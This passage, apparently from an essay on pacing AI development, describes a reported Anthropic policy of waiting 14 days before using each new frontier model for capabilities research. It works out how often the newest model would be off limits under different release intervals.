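The third step is a delay in the loop itself. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait has more effect when new models arrive more often. If one arrives every 90 days, the newest model is off limits for this research 16% of the time, and if one arrives every 30 days, 47%. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.
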